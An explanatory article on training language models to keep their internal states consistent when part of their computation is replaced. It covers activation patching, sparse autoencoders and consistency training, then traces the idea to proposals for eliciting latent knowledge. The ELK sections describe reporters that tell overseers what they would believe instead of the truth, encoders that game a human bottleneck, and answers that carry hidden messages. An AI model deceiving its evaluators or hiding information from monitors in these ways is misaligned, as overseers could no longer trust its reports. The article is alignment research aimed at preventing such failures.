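# Training AI models to keep the same internal states when part of their computation is replaced

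## What is replaced, and what has to stay the same?

A neural network computes its output through a long series of intermediate results. Researchers can replace one of these results with a value from another run of the network, an approximation from a smaller network, or a written summary that a person has read and perhaps edited. The rest of the network then continues the computation from the substitute.

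By a lenient standard, the network still works after part of its computation is replaced if its final answer stays the same or nearly the same. A stricter standard also requires the intermediate results after the substitution to stay close to what they would have been without it. Researchers have trained language models, and parts that they insert into language models, to both standards. The experiments have used machine-made substitutes, and using a human summary as the substitute is still mostly a proposal.

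### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and each layer of the model then updates that list in turn. The list of numbers at a given layer and token position is an activation, or internal state. Some authors prefer "representation", and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "representation" and "activation" interchangeably.

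Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the state it receives. Each computes a result and adds it on, so that every position carries a running total through the whole stack, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the state halfway through that layer, once attention has made its addition, then

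$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives this form, which leaves out a rescaling step that real models also perform. In this form, the state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model takes this prediction from the last position, the only one with access to the whole prompt.

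*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state. Processing a ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 states, one for each token after each layer, or about 1.3 million numbers.

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, replacements can differ greatly in how much of the original computation they leave in place. If a researcher overwrites the residual stream at layer 16 at every position, the later layers receive no information about the prompt except what the substitute contains. If the researcher overwrites only one position, attention in later layers can still retrieve information from the others. If the researcher replaces only the output of one MLP, one term in a long sum changes and the rest of the sum remains.

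### Freezing weights

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. They are set during training and, unlike activations, don't change with each prompt. In a training step, a program runs the model on some data and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the result is from what the trainer wanted. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

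Freezing some of the weights means leaving them unchanged during training. The frozen part still runs, and the training signal still passes back through it, so a trainer can insert a new component at layer 6, freeze everything else, and adjust the component based on layer 12's output.

A layer's activations can change even when its weights are frozen. If layer 7 receives an unfamiliar state, it will compute an unfamiliar result with the same weights.

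### Activation patching, step by step

The simplest way to replace part of a computation involves no training at all. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two short prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In a 12-layer model, one version of the experiment would go like this:

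1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. The model favours "Paris" as the next word.
2. Start a second run on "The Colosseum is in". Left alone, this run would favour "Rome".
3. When the second run reaches layer 8, overwrite the state at the landmark's last token with the saved state from the Louvre run.
4. Let layers 9 to 12 compute as usual. States at earlier positions stay as they were, since attention only looks backwards. States at the landmark and at the words after it can change.
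5. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched run.

If patching makes "Paris" much more likely relative to "Rome", the copied state carried information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the patched output usually falls somewhere between the outputs of the two ordinary runs. The prompts should differ in only one respect and have the same number of tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends a method for making such pairs that keeps the token counts equal.

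Most patching studies measure only the model's output, but the same experiments can also measure later internal states. In *pyvene*, a software library for such experiments, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show a run that overwrites a state at layer 8 and then records the state at layer 10. The recorded state is a downstream activation, meaning one that the model computes after the point of insertion. The stricter standard is based on comparing this activation with its counterpart from a run with no replacement.

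The direction of copying also matters. In a clean run, the model completes a prompt correctly, and in a corrupted run, it gets an altered version of the prompt wrong. Copying a state from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the model needs the original state to keep the answer. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the answer depends on two components at once, so repairing either one alone in the corrupted run does not restore the answer, but damaging either one in the clean run breaks it.

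### Four choices that separate the methods

A patch replaces part of a model's computation with fixed numbers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention and distinguishes it from a soft intervention, which swaps in a new mechanism that computes a value for each input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one such mechanism. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which people hope to interpret one by one, and its output is an imperfect copy of the original activation. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes the activation in words and another turns the words back into an activation.

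Some closely related work changes the prompt instead of replacing part of the model's computation. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines consistency training as training a language model to behave similarly across a set of related inputs. A typical pair is a multiple-choice question and the same question with a cue that points to a particular answer.

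The trainer can compare the substitute with the original activation at the point where the substitute is inserted. The baseline natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this. It takes the state at one token position from layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B, and training rewards the describing model when the reconstructed state is close to the original.

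In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead pass the SAE's output through the rest of the network. In one variant they compare only the final probabilities, and in the other they also compare the states at every later layer. They don't compare states at the insertion layer in either variant, so the SAE can drop anything the later layers don't use.

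**What training changes.** Braun and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps a finished SAE fixed and adapts the model to it. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), this is meant to reduce the drop in performance that the SAE's imperfect copies cause. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) trained the model together with an inserted "codebook", a relative of the SAE. Interchange intervention training, which Wu and colleagues' library supports, trains the model while patches are in place.

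When the model is frozen, the training target is whatever it computes on the same input without the inserted component. When the model itself is being trained, that target can change during training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to have the same activations with and without a misleading cue, and takes the target activations from the model as it was before this training began. Without a fixed target of some kind, the loss could fall because both sets of activations had drifted towards each other, regardless of the effect on the model's abilities. Interchange intervention training needs a different kind of target, because copying a state from one input into another is supposed to change the answer. For example, if the right state is copied from "The capital of Italy is" into "The capital of Spain is", the model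 is trained to answer "Rome".

The table groups the main methods by these choices. BCT stands for bias-augmented consistency training and ACT for activation consistency training, the two methods that Irpan and colleagues compare.

| Method | What goes in | Where the comparison happens | What training changes | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | State from another run | Usually the output | Nothing | None; it only measures |
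| SAE, standard training | SAE | Insertion point | SAE | Original state |
| SAE, end-to-end | SAE | Output | SAE | Original output |
| SAE, end-to-end plus downstream | SAE | Output and later layers | SAE | Original output and later states |
| Model adapted to an SAE | Fixed SAE | Output | Model | Original output |
| NLA | Text, turned back into a state | Insertion point | Both text models | Original state |
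| Interchange intervention training | State from another run | Output | Model | Answer that the swap implies |
| BCT | Nothing; the prompt gains a cue | Output | Model | Model's earlier response without the cue |
| ACT | Nothing; the prompt gains a cue | Internal states | Model | Model's earlier states without the cue |

### Two losses in one notation

Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ in the reference run, and $y$ for the probabilities that this run gives to the next token. A hat marks the same quantities in the altered run, where a component has gone in or the prompt has changed: $\hat h_{\ell,t}$ and $\hat y$. The output loss is then

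$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \hat y).$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference run gives "Paris" 90% and "Rome" 10%, and the altered run gives them 60% and 40%. The top answer is still "Paris", so accuracy doesn't change, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.31. Zhang and Nanda put the reference distribution first, as in this example, while Braun and colleagues put the altered one first. When the target is a single token rather than a distribution, the formula reduces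 to $-\log \hat y$ for that token. This is the standard loss for training a language model on text, and BCT uses it.

The internal consistency loss compares states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(\ell,t)\in C} \big\|\hat h_{\ell,t} - h_{\ell,t}\big\|^2.$$

For each pair of states, subtract one list from the other, square the differences and add them up; then average over $C$, the set of layers and positions that the trainer has chosen to compare. For Braun and colleagues, $C$ covers the layers after the inserted SAE. For ACT it covers all layers, at token positions that the two prompts share. A trainer can use $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ alone, as ACT does, or add it to the output loss with a weight $\beta$:

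$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}.$$

Setting $\beta$ to zero restores the lenient standard. Any value above zero requires extra computation and gives the trainer another number to tune, so the internal consistency loss is worth using only if it provides a benefit that the output loss does not.

Braun and colleagues added it because they worried that an SAE trained only to reproduce the output might rely on some transformation in a later layer that the original network never uses, or uses for something else. The probabilities would then be right, but the model would have computed them differently. With a human summary, the person would have approved a text without knowing how the rest of the model used it.

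Patching experiments give some independent reason not to judge a model's internal computation by its outputs. Researchers have found attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that do little until another head fails, then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution. Someone who looked only at the output would see the remaining 0.3 and underestimate how much the computation had changed.

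Braun and colleagues also give the opposing argument. A network's states contain much information that has little effect on its output, and a loss that requires faithful copies of those states may cause the inserted component to use its limited capacity to reproduce that information.

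## Where did the idea of passing a model's thinking through a human come from?

The idea of putting a human, or a simulation of one, in the middle of a model's computation dates from early 2022, when several researchers proposed versions of it as answers to a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center, which then offered prizes for solutions.

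### The vault, the diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the system takes those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

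Some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond while the footage still looks good, by swapping in a fake or by putting a screen in front of the lens that plays a film of the undisturbed room. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because of the screen, something in its internal states must represent the screen. The forecast depends on this latent knowledge, but the footage doesn't reveal it. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on them, since a more capable system might find plans that fool those too.

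They planned to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, which they can do reliably only for situations they understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer correctly in hard ones.

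### Two reporters with the same score

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The two nets can have quite different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

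A direct translator converts the values in the predictor's net into values in the human's net. For the diamond, it could go through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then check which of the human's options covers that point. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the two would answer as follows:

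| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen playing old footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two situations correctly, and the reporters agree there, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel a few examples, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. Better labels don't solve this problem either. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to trick the others, and then label the footage with what really happened. A reporter that simulated a more careful observer, one who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of, would still match all those labels.

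*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into a theorem. In the paper, an agent is honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own beliefs. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that its evaluator, human or not, would think most probable. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training procedure that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training may then produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their pattern, then every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

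The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome when the feedback is perfect. It also doesn't cover procedures that favour some capable agents over others for reasons besides their answers, so such a procedure might avoid the bad outcome. Four years earlier, the alignment researcher Alex Turner had tried to design one.

### Turner's simulated human

Turner's *ELK Proposal* (2022) is an attempt to make honest translation useful for predicting the video. The system does part of its computing inside a simulation of the person who labelled the training data. The simulation's weights are frozen, and Turner assumes for simplicity that it is perfect and that it, too, reasons with a Bayes net. If the system has $n$ steps in which to compute and the human net gets a fraction $p$ of them, one run goes like this:

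1. The predictor receives the first part of the video and the planned actions, and computes for $(1-p)n/2$ steps.
2. An encoder translates the predictor's state into values for the variables in the human net.
3. The human net reasons from those values for $pn$ steps.
4. A decoder translates the result back into a form that the predictor can use.
5. The predictor computes for the remaining $(1-p)n/2$ steps and outputs the rest of the video.
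6. The encoder translates the predictor's final state into the human net once more, and the reporter reads the answer to a question from there.

With $n = 90$ and $p = 1/3$, the predictor runs for 30 steps, the human net for the next 30, and the predictor for the last 30. Training adjusts the predictor, encoder, decoder and reporter together to reduce the error in the predicted video and the error in the answers.

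If the encoder works like a human simulator, it calculates what a person would conclude from the footage and writes those conclusions into the human net. The answers are right in training, but the human net has nothing left to work out, so the system wastes $pn$ steps and predicts the video less accurately. An encoder that passes on the predictor's findings gives the human net something to reason about. Turner also expected the reporter to be easier to train than in the original set-up, because it only has to learn how a person looks up an answer among their own beliefs, and the human net stays the same size however large the predictor becomes.

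The encoder's translation sometimes goes on to the decoder and sometimes to the reporter. If the two occasions differed in any way that the encoder could detect, it could translate honestly when the system needed help with the video, and simulate a human when a question was coming. Turner therefore varies the procedure at random during training:

- The hand-off to the human net comes at varying times, so the encoder can't infer from the predictor's progress that a question is next.
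- The fraction $p$ ranges from 0 to 1, including both ends. When it is close to 1, the predictor has so little time of its own that it needs the human net even for videos it could otherwise have predicted perfectly. When it is 0, the predictor gets practice at working alone.
- The human net runs for a varying number of steps before the reporter reads it. Otherwise the encoder could plant beliefs that give the right answer if the reporter reads them at once, but develop into something that only the decoder can use if the net keeps running.

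After training, the operators could set $p$ to 0 permanently. The predictor would then run on its own, and the human net would be used only to answer questions. Turner suspected that the predictor would still lose some capability, since it might have learned to compute in ways that are easier to translate but less powerful.

A commenter on the proposal saw another problem with a single hand-off in the middle. The predictor might reason in human-like terms until the hand-off and then switch to its own terms, which would make the encoder useless for the final state. The commenter suggested going back and forth a random number of times, at random intervals.

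### Answers, notes and guessed activations

Turner's predictor keeps its own state while the human net runs, and it can ignore whatever the decoder returns. *ELK contest submission*, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, removes that option by making the predictor forecast the video from a reporter's answers to its questions. The reporter has access to the model's picture of the world. The predictor learns what to ask through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error with a reward for accurate forecasts. Training on human-written answers is meant to keep the exchange close to natural language.

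A reporter that simulated a human would leave out facts that a person wouldn't notice, and the forecast would be less accurate whenever the video depended on one of them. The training data must therefore include videos that take better-than-human understanding to predict. The predictor could also easily bypass the bottleneck by asking "what was the input" and doing all the reasoning itself, or the reporter could encode extra information in the wording of its answers. Krakovna and colleagues would penalise answers that are long or highly variable, and exchanges that don't resemble human ones. They concede that such penalties don't stop hidden messages in general, and that a limit on length could make the predictor less competitive.

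Hoagy Cunningham, another prizewinner, proposed a model that, at random steps of its computation, would have to write its internal state as text, discard everything else, and rebuild the state from the text. Before the rebuilding, a language model he called the Synonymizer would reword the text without changing its meaning, to destroy any private code. Turner's human net is supposed to contribute reasoning of its own, whereas Cunningham's text step only filters what gets through. He too planned to let the finished model compute without this step, with the text serving as a running commentary for people to read. Natural language autoencoders now learn a similar translation into text and back, for single activations.

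The contest drew 197 proposals, most of which fell into a few families, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Both of these entries belong to the family with the most prizewinners, which rewards a reporter for being useful to another AI. In its most common version, a second model reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guesses are better. A human simulator's answers would contain nothing about the screen in front of the lens, so the second model would guess those activations badly. This version gives training a target inside the predictor, in addition to the predicted video and the answers. However, the target is the activations that the reporter reads, so it doesn't constrain anything the predictor computes afterwards. As with the question-and-answer design, the main objection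 was that a reporter could raise its score by hiding information in its answers.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing another way to use the predictor's states, by penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the activations change only a little. Suppose a thief raises the screen faster in each of ten attempts, and on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. Hardly anything has changed since the ninth attempt, but a human simulator would switch its answer from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center replied with the counterexample of a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one sentence barely changes the list but greatly changes what it describes. An internal consistency loss has the same problem, because it also treats a small distance between activations as a sign that little has changed.

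Some contestants tried to extrapolate from good human judgement to better judgement without changing the predictor's computation. One way was to tag each training answer with the quality of the evaluation behind it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It conditions the model on many levels of oversight during training, to draw on its knowledge of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center worried that a model trained the earlier way might behave badly when given a quality level that no real evaluator could have produced, and the same worry seems to apply here.

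### Dishonest ways to get help from a human

Turner's argument works only if honest translation is the best way to get useful work out of the human net. Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, described an encoder that gets the same help without honest translation. It uses the predictor's understanding of the room to calculate what several additional cameras would show, and passes this imaginary footage to the human net. In training, the footage gives the human net an accurate picture of the room, so the reporter's answers are correct and the human net's reasoning should help the predictor about as much as it would after a direct translation. But if a theft would fool the imaginary cameras too, the footage still shows the diamond, and the reporter answers that it is safe even though the predictor's states encode that it is gone.

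The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives two reasons to doubt that enough imaginary cameras, in the right places, would catch any thief. Very advanced machinery could replace the objects in a room with copies that pass almost any test. More realistically, an AI system might look for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. If it would have tampered with an extra camera too, the tampered reading is arguably the correct answer to the question of what that camera would have shown.

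The Alignment Research Center's prize results contain an objection in which the human net's beliefs have even less to do with events in the vault. Suppose the predictor needs the result of some calculation $C$, perhaps a piece of its own physics. The encoder could describe to the human net a world where a computer in the corner is running $C$ and its output affects what happens next. The human net would have to compute $C$ to predict what happens next, and the decoder could then read off the result. The predictor would be making nearly perfect use of the human net's computation, even though the human net's beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the diamond.

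In Turner's design, the encoder would also have to put correct answers to the training questions in the human net, where the reporter reads them. The AI researcher Leo Gao pointed out that the encoder could do this and still simulate the human. It could set the few variables that the reporter reads to the right answers and use all the others to store the predictor's own work. Gao added that honest translation probably gets harder as predictors become more sophisticated, while simulating a human does not.

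Hubinger's objection seems the hardest of these to dismiss. Video is an ordinary way to inform a person, and his encoder passes on nothing false in any situation that people can check. The described computer needs a scenario that steers human reasoning very precisely, and that might be hard to find.

Turner agreed that Hubinger's case was a definite counterexample and that the proposal fails in the worst case. He gave a 90% probability that no simple design avoids all counterexamples. In the comments, a reader asked why the best use of the human net would involve clearly explaining what the predictor expects. The reader suggested that the net could just as well look at several video clips and pick the most realistic one, or serve as a "reservoir" for computations with no human meaning. Turner agreed that his architecture would lead to this kind of use. He had argued that the intended system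 would solve the problem, not that it was the only system with the lowest loss.

These count as failures under a deliberately strict standard. Christiano and colleagues want methods that keep working however capable AI systems become, so they reject a proposal as soon as someone describes one plausible case in which it fails. The Alignment Research Center claims only that its counterexamples are possible, so they don't establish how often training would find an encoder like Hubinger's in practice.

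### Adding a comparison of later states

The proposals by Turner and by Krakovna and colleagues both train on predictions and answers. Neither compares the model's states after the detour with the states it would have reached otherwise. Cunningham suggested such a comparison in one sentence of his contest entry. He was answering the objection that the state rebuilt from the notes might never resemble an ordinary one, and that the model might learn to treat it as a separate kind of state. He proposed training for similarity between the rebuilt and ordinary states, as in EfficientZero, a system that learns to play video games.

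The objection matters because Cunningham meant people to use the model without the detour in the end. If the model computes one way after writing notes and another way when left alone, the notes are a poor guide to what it does without the detour. Cunningham later raised the related worry that the notes might lose so much detail that the model would always be much less capable after the detour than without it, and people could then not extrapolate from one case to the other.

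In Turner's design, an internal consistency loss would be an addition to the two errors that he already trains on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}.$$

The last term would compare the predictor's states after the decoder with its states at the same steps of a run with $p = 0$, which doesn't use the human net. On its own this might achieve little, because the predictor still has its saved state and could match the reference by ignoring the human net, at least when $p$ is small. The term would do more in Cunningham's design, where everything in the later states has to come from the notes or the model's general knowledge. In the question-and-answer design, the predictor always works from the reporter's answers, so a trainer would first have to build an unrestricted predictor as a reference.

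The added term also conflicts with part of Turner's plan. He wants the human net to improve the prediction, but an internal consistency loss penalises any change to the later states, including changes that improve the prediction. If a real person were in the loop, the loss would also penalise their corrections unless the trainer changed the target to match.

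## What does matching internal states rule out that matching outputs does not?

An internal consistency loss takes extra computation and can penalise a person's corrections, so it has to exclude something that an output loss lets through. Suppose a trainer inserts a component at layer $\ell$ of a language model and freezes every layer after it. With a hat marking the run that contains the component,

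$$\hat h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t}\ \text{for all } t \;\Rightarrow\; \hat h_{k,t} = h_{k,t}\ \text{for all } t \text{ and all } k > \ell \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y = y.$$

If the inserted states match the originals exactly, all the downstream activations and the outputs also match, because each frozen layer is a fixed function of the states it receives.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove this for the standard transformer design and test it with activation patching. They ran a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, on the question "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its states at one layer with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra", and its output probabilities had a KL divergence of exactly zero from those of an ordinary run on the Australian question. This held at each of the model's 30 layers. A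 component that returns its input unchanged should also have no effect, and in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) such a component left all of GPT-2's logits exactly the same.

A trainer who has matched the residual stream doesn't need to compare attention separately. The model uses fixed matrices to calculate attention's "keys" and "values" from the states at each position, so identical states give identical keys and values.

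The guarantee depends on the later layers staying frozen. If training also changes their weights, the states at layer 9 can differ even when those at layer 8 match perfectly.

### Why every token position counts

Comparing states only at the last position, where the model predicts the next token, can miss damage to states at earlier positions. Later layers also use those earlier states through attention, and continue to do so as the text grows. A state near the start of a document may hold a name that the model needs only on the last page. If the replacement component damages that state, the model can still predict the next token correctly but get a token 500 places later wrong.

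Qasim and colleagues measured how much models rely on earlier positions by restricting them to the most recent tokens while they generated 250 new ones. With 256 tokens kept, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced the same token as the unrestricted model 88% of the time, and SmolLM2-135M did so 34% of the time. With eight tokens kept, neither model matched its unrestricted version more than 2% of the time.

The set $C$ of compared states should therefore cover all the positions the model will read later. In some models, such as Gemma 3, most layers attend to a sliding window of recent tokens, and those layers depend on each token's place in the window as well as on the states.

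### The right answer from the wrong states

The implications don't hold in reverse. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its middle layer computes three values:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. The output is half the sum of the three values in the middle layer. For the inputs 5 and 3, those values are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

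Now suppose that someone inserts a component before the middle layer to swap the two numbers. The middle layer then contains 0, 2 and 8, and the output is still 5. The output will be right for every pair of numbers, so an output loss would give this component a perfect score. But $y_1$ and $y_2$ record which number was larger, and they are wrong whenever the numbers differ.

Downstream activations can also match when the inserted state does not. If the network's input had included a third number that the middle layer never used, the component could have set it to anything. This is less likely in a transformer, because its layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. A difference at layer 8 is still present at layer 9 unless layer 9 cancels it. Later states can therefore carry information that no layer has used for the answer, and comparing those states can detect its loss.

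The last state is an exception to the claim that outputs leave the internal states open. A model's vocabulary usually contains many more tokens than a state has numbers, so the full set of output probabilities puts many constraints on the last state. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known theorem. If two models give identical probabilities on all inputs, and the states and the token vectors of one model span the whole space, then the two models' last states are the same up to an invertible linear map. When the two runs share a frozen final matrix, that map is the identity, so the last states are equal. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers.

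It also requires the probabilities to be identical, and training only makes them close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have last representations that no linear map brings close together. This happens because the KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely tokens, although their logits depend on the state as much as other tokens' logits do. For models that give every token a probability of at least $\tau$, Nielsen and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the logits is at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. If $\tau$ is one in a million, that factor is about 760 million, so the limit allows large differences even when the KL divergence is tiny.

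Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures of birds. Each picture had a species label and one annotated attribute, such as the colour of the crest. They first trained a "teacher" network on both, and then trained "students" to reproduce only the teacher's species predictions. To see whether the attribute was still there, they fitted a simple linear classifier, or probe, to each network's last representation:

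| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Random guessing would score about 0.03 on the attribute. The student trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy but lost nearly all the linearly readable information about the attribute. The other two students kept most of it, even though they were also trained only on the teacher's outputs, so a better output loss can preserve some of the information that an internal loss would. However, the students had their own weights in every layer, which gave them more freedom than a component inserted before frozen layers would have. Experiments with inserted sparse autoencoders test the case with frozen layers.

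### The diamond as two numbers

An invented numerical example based on the guarded diamond shows what the two losses measure. The state at the insertion point consists of two numbers, $d$ and $c$. The value of $d$ is 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is gone, while $c$ is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The later layers pass both numbers along, but the output, a prediction of the footage, uses only $c$.

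The inserted component returns $(c, c)$. It fills in the diamond's location from the footage, as a person watching the screen would. Over 1,000 cases, the result is:

| What happens | Cases | Original state $(d, c)$ | State after insertion | Output error | Squared internal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 900 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| A thief takes it in full view | 50 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
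| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | 50 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The output error is zero in every case. The mean squared internal error is 50/1,000, or 0.05, and all of it comes from the tampered cases. A trainer using only the output loss would have no reason to change the component, but an internal consistency loss would push it to pass on the real $d$. If someone later attaches a reporter that reads the later states, it can detect that the diamond is gone only if those states still contain $d$.

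The internal loss doesn't require human labels for $d$, which would be wrong in the tampered cases. Its target is the state that the original model computed, so nobody has to know which 50 cases involve tampering, or even which number represents the diamond.

However, the data must include inputs on which $d$ and $c$ differ. If the trainer removes the 50 tampered cases, both errors are zero and the component looks like a perfect copy. If one remains among 1,000 cases, the mean error is about 0.001, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary copying errors. Geiger and colleagues note that an approximation can be judged by its largest error instead of its average. Here the largest error is 1 if the data contain at least one tampered case, but no statistic can reveal the difference if they contain none.

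The original model must also compute $d$ and keep it in later layers. If it never computed whether the diamond was there, the reference states don't contain $d$, so matching them can't preserve it. If it computed this but erased the result in the next layer, comparing downstream activations would miss the component's mistake, and only a comparison at the insertion point would detect it. A model that is itself in training also needs a fixed target, because otherwise it could stop computing $d$ in both runs.

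### Near matches

Inserted components rarely match the original states exactly. How much a near match guarantees depends on how far the remaining layers can stretch a difference. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if, for all inputs $a$ and $b$,

$$\|f(a) - f(b)\| \le K\,\|a - b\|.$$

If the remaining layers can stretch a difference by at most 50 times, an internal error of 0.1 can cause an output error of up to 5. If only one token's logit is off by 5, its odds against any other token change by a factor of about 150. These bounds multiply across successive layers, so ten layers that each stretch a difference by at most 1.5 times can together stretch it by up to about 58 times.

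For real transformers, the Lipschitz bounds that researchers can calculate are either too large to be useful or small only when the model is restricted in ways that reduce its accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained 145-million-parameter models while limiting the size of their weight matrices. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, against 39.4% for an unrestricted model. When they loosened the limits enough to match the unrestricted model, the bound for the whole network rose to $10^{264}$. The model doesn't come near this worst case in practice, and its largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

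Part of the difficulty is that attention can amplify small differences in its inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this amplification has no finite bound in the standard form of attention if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Real models keep the inputs within limits by rescaling states before attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that, within such limits, the worst possible amplification grows with the square root of the text's length. On real text in the language models GPT-2 and BERT, the growth was closer to the fourth root. At that rate, a text 16 times as long would double the amplification, rather than quadruple it as in the worst case.

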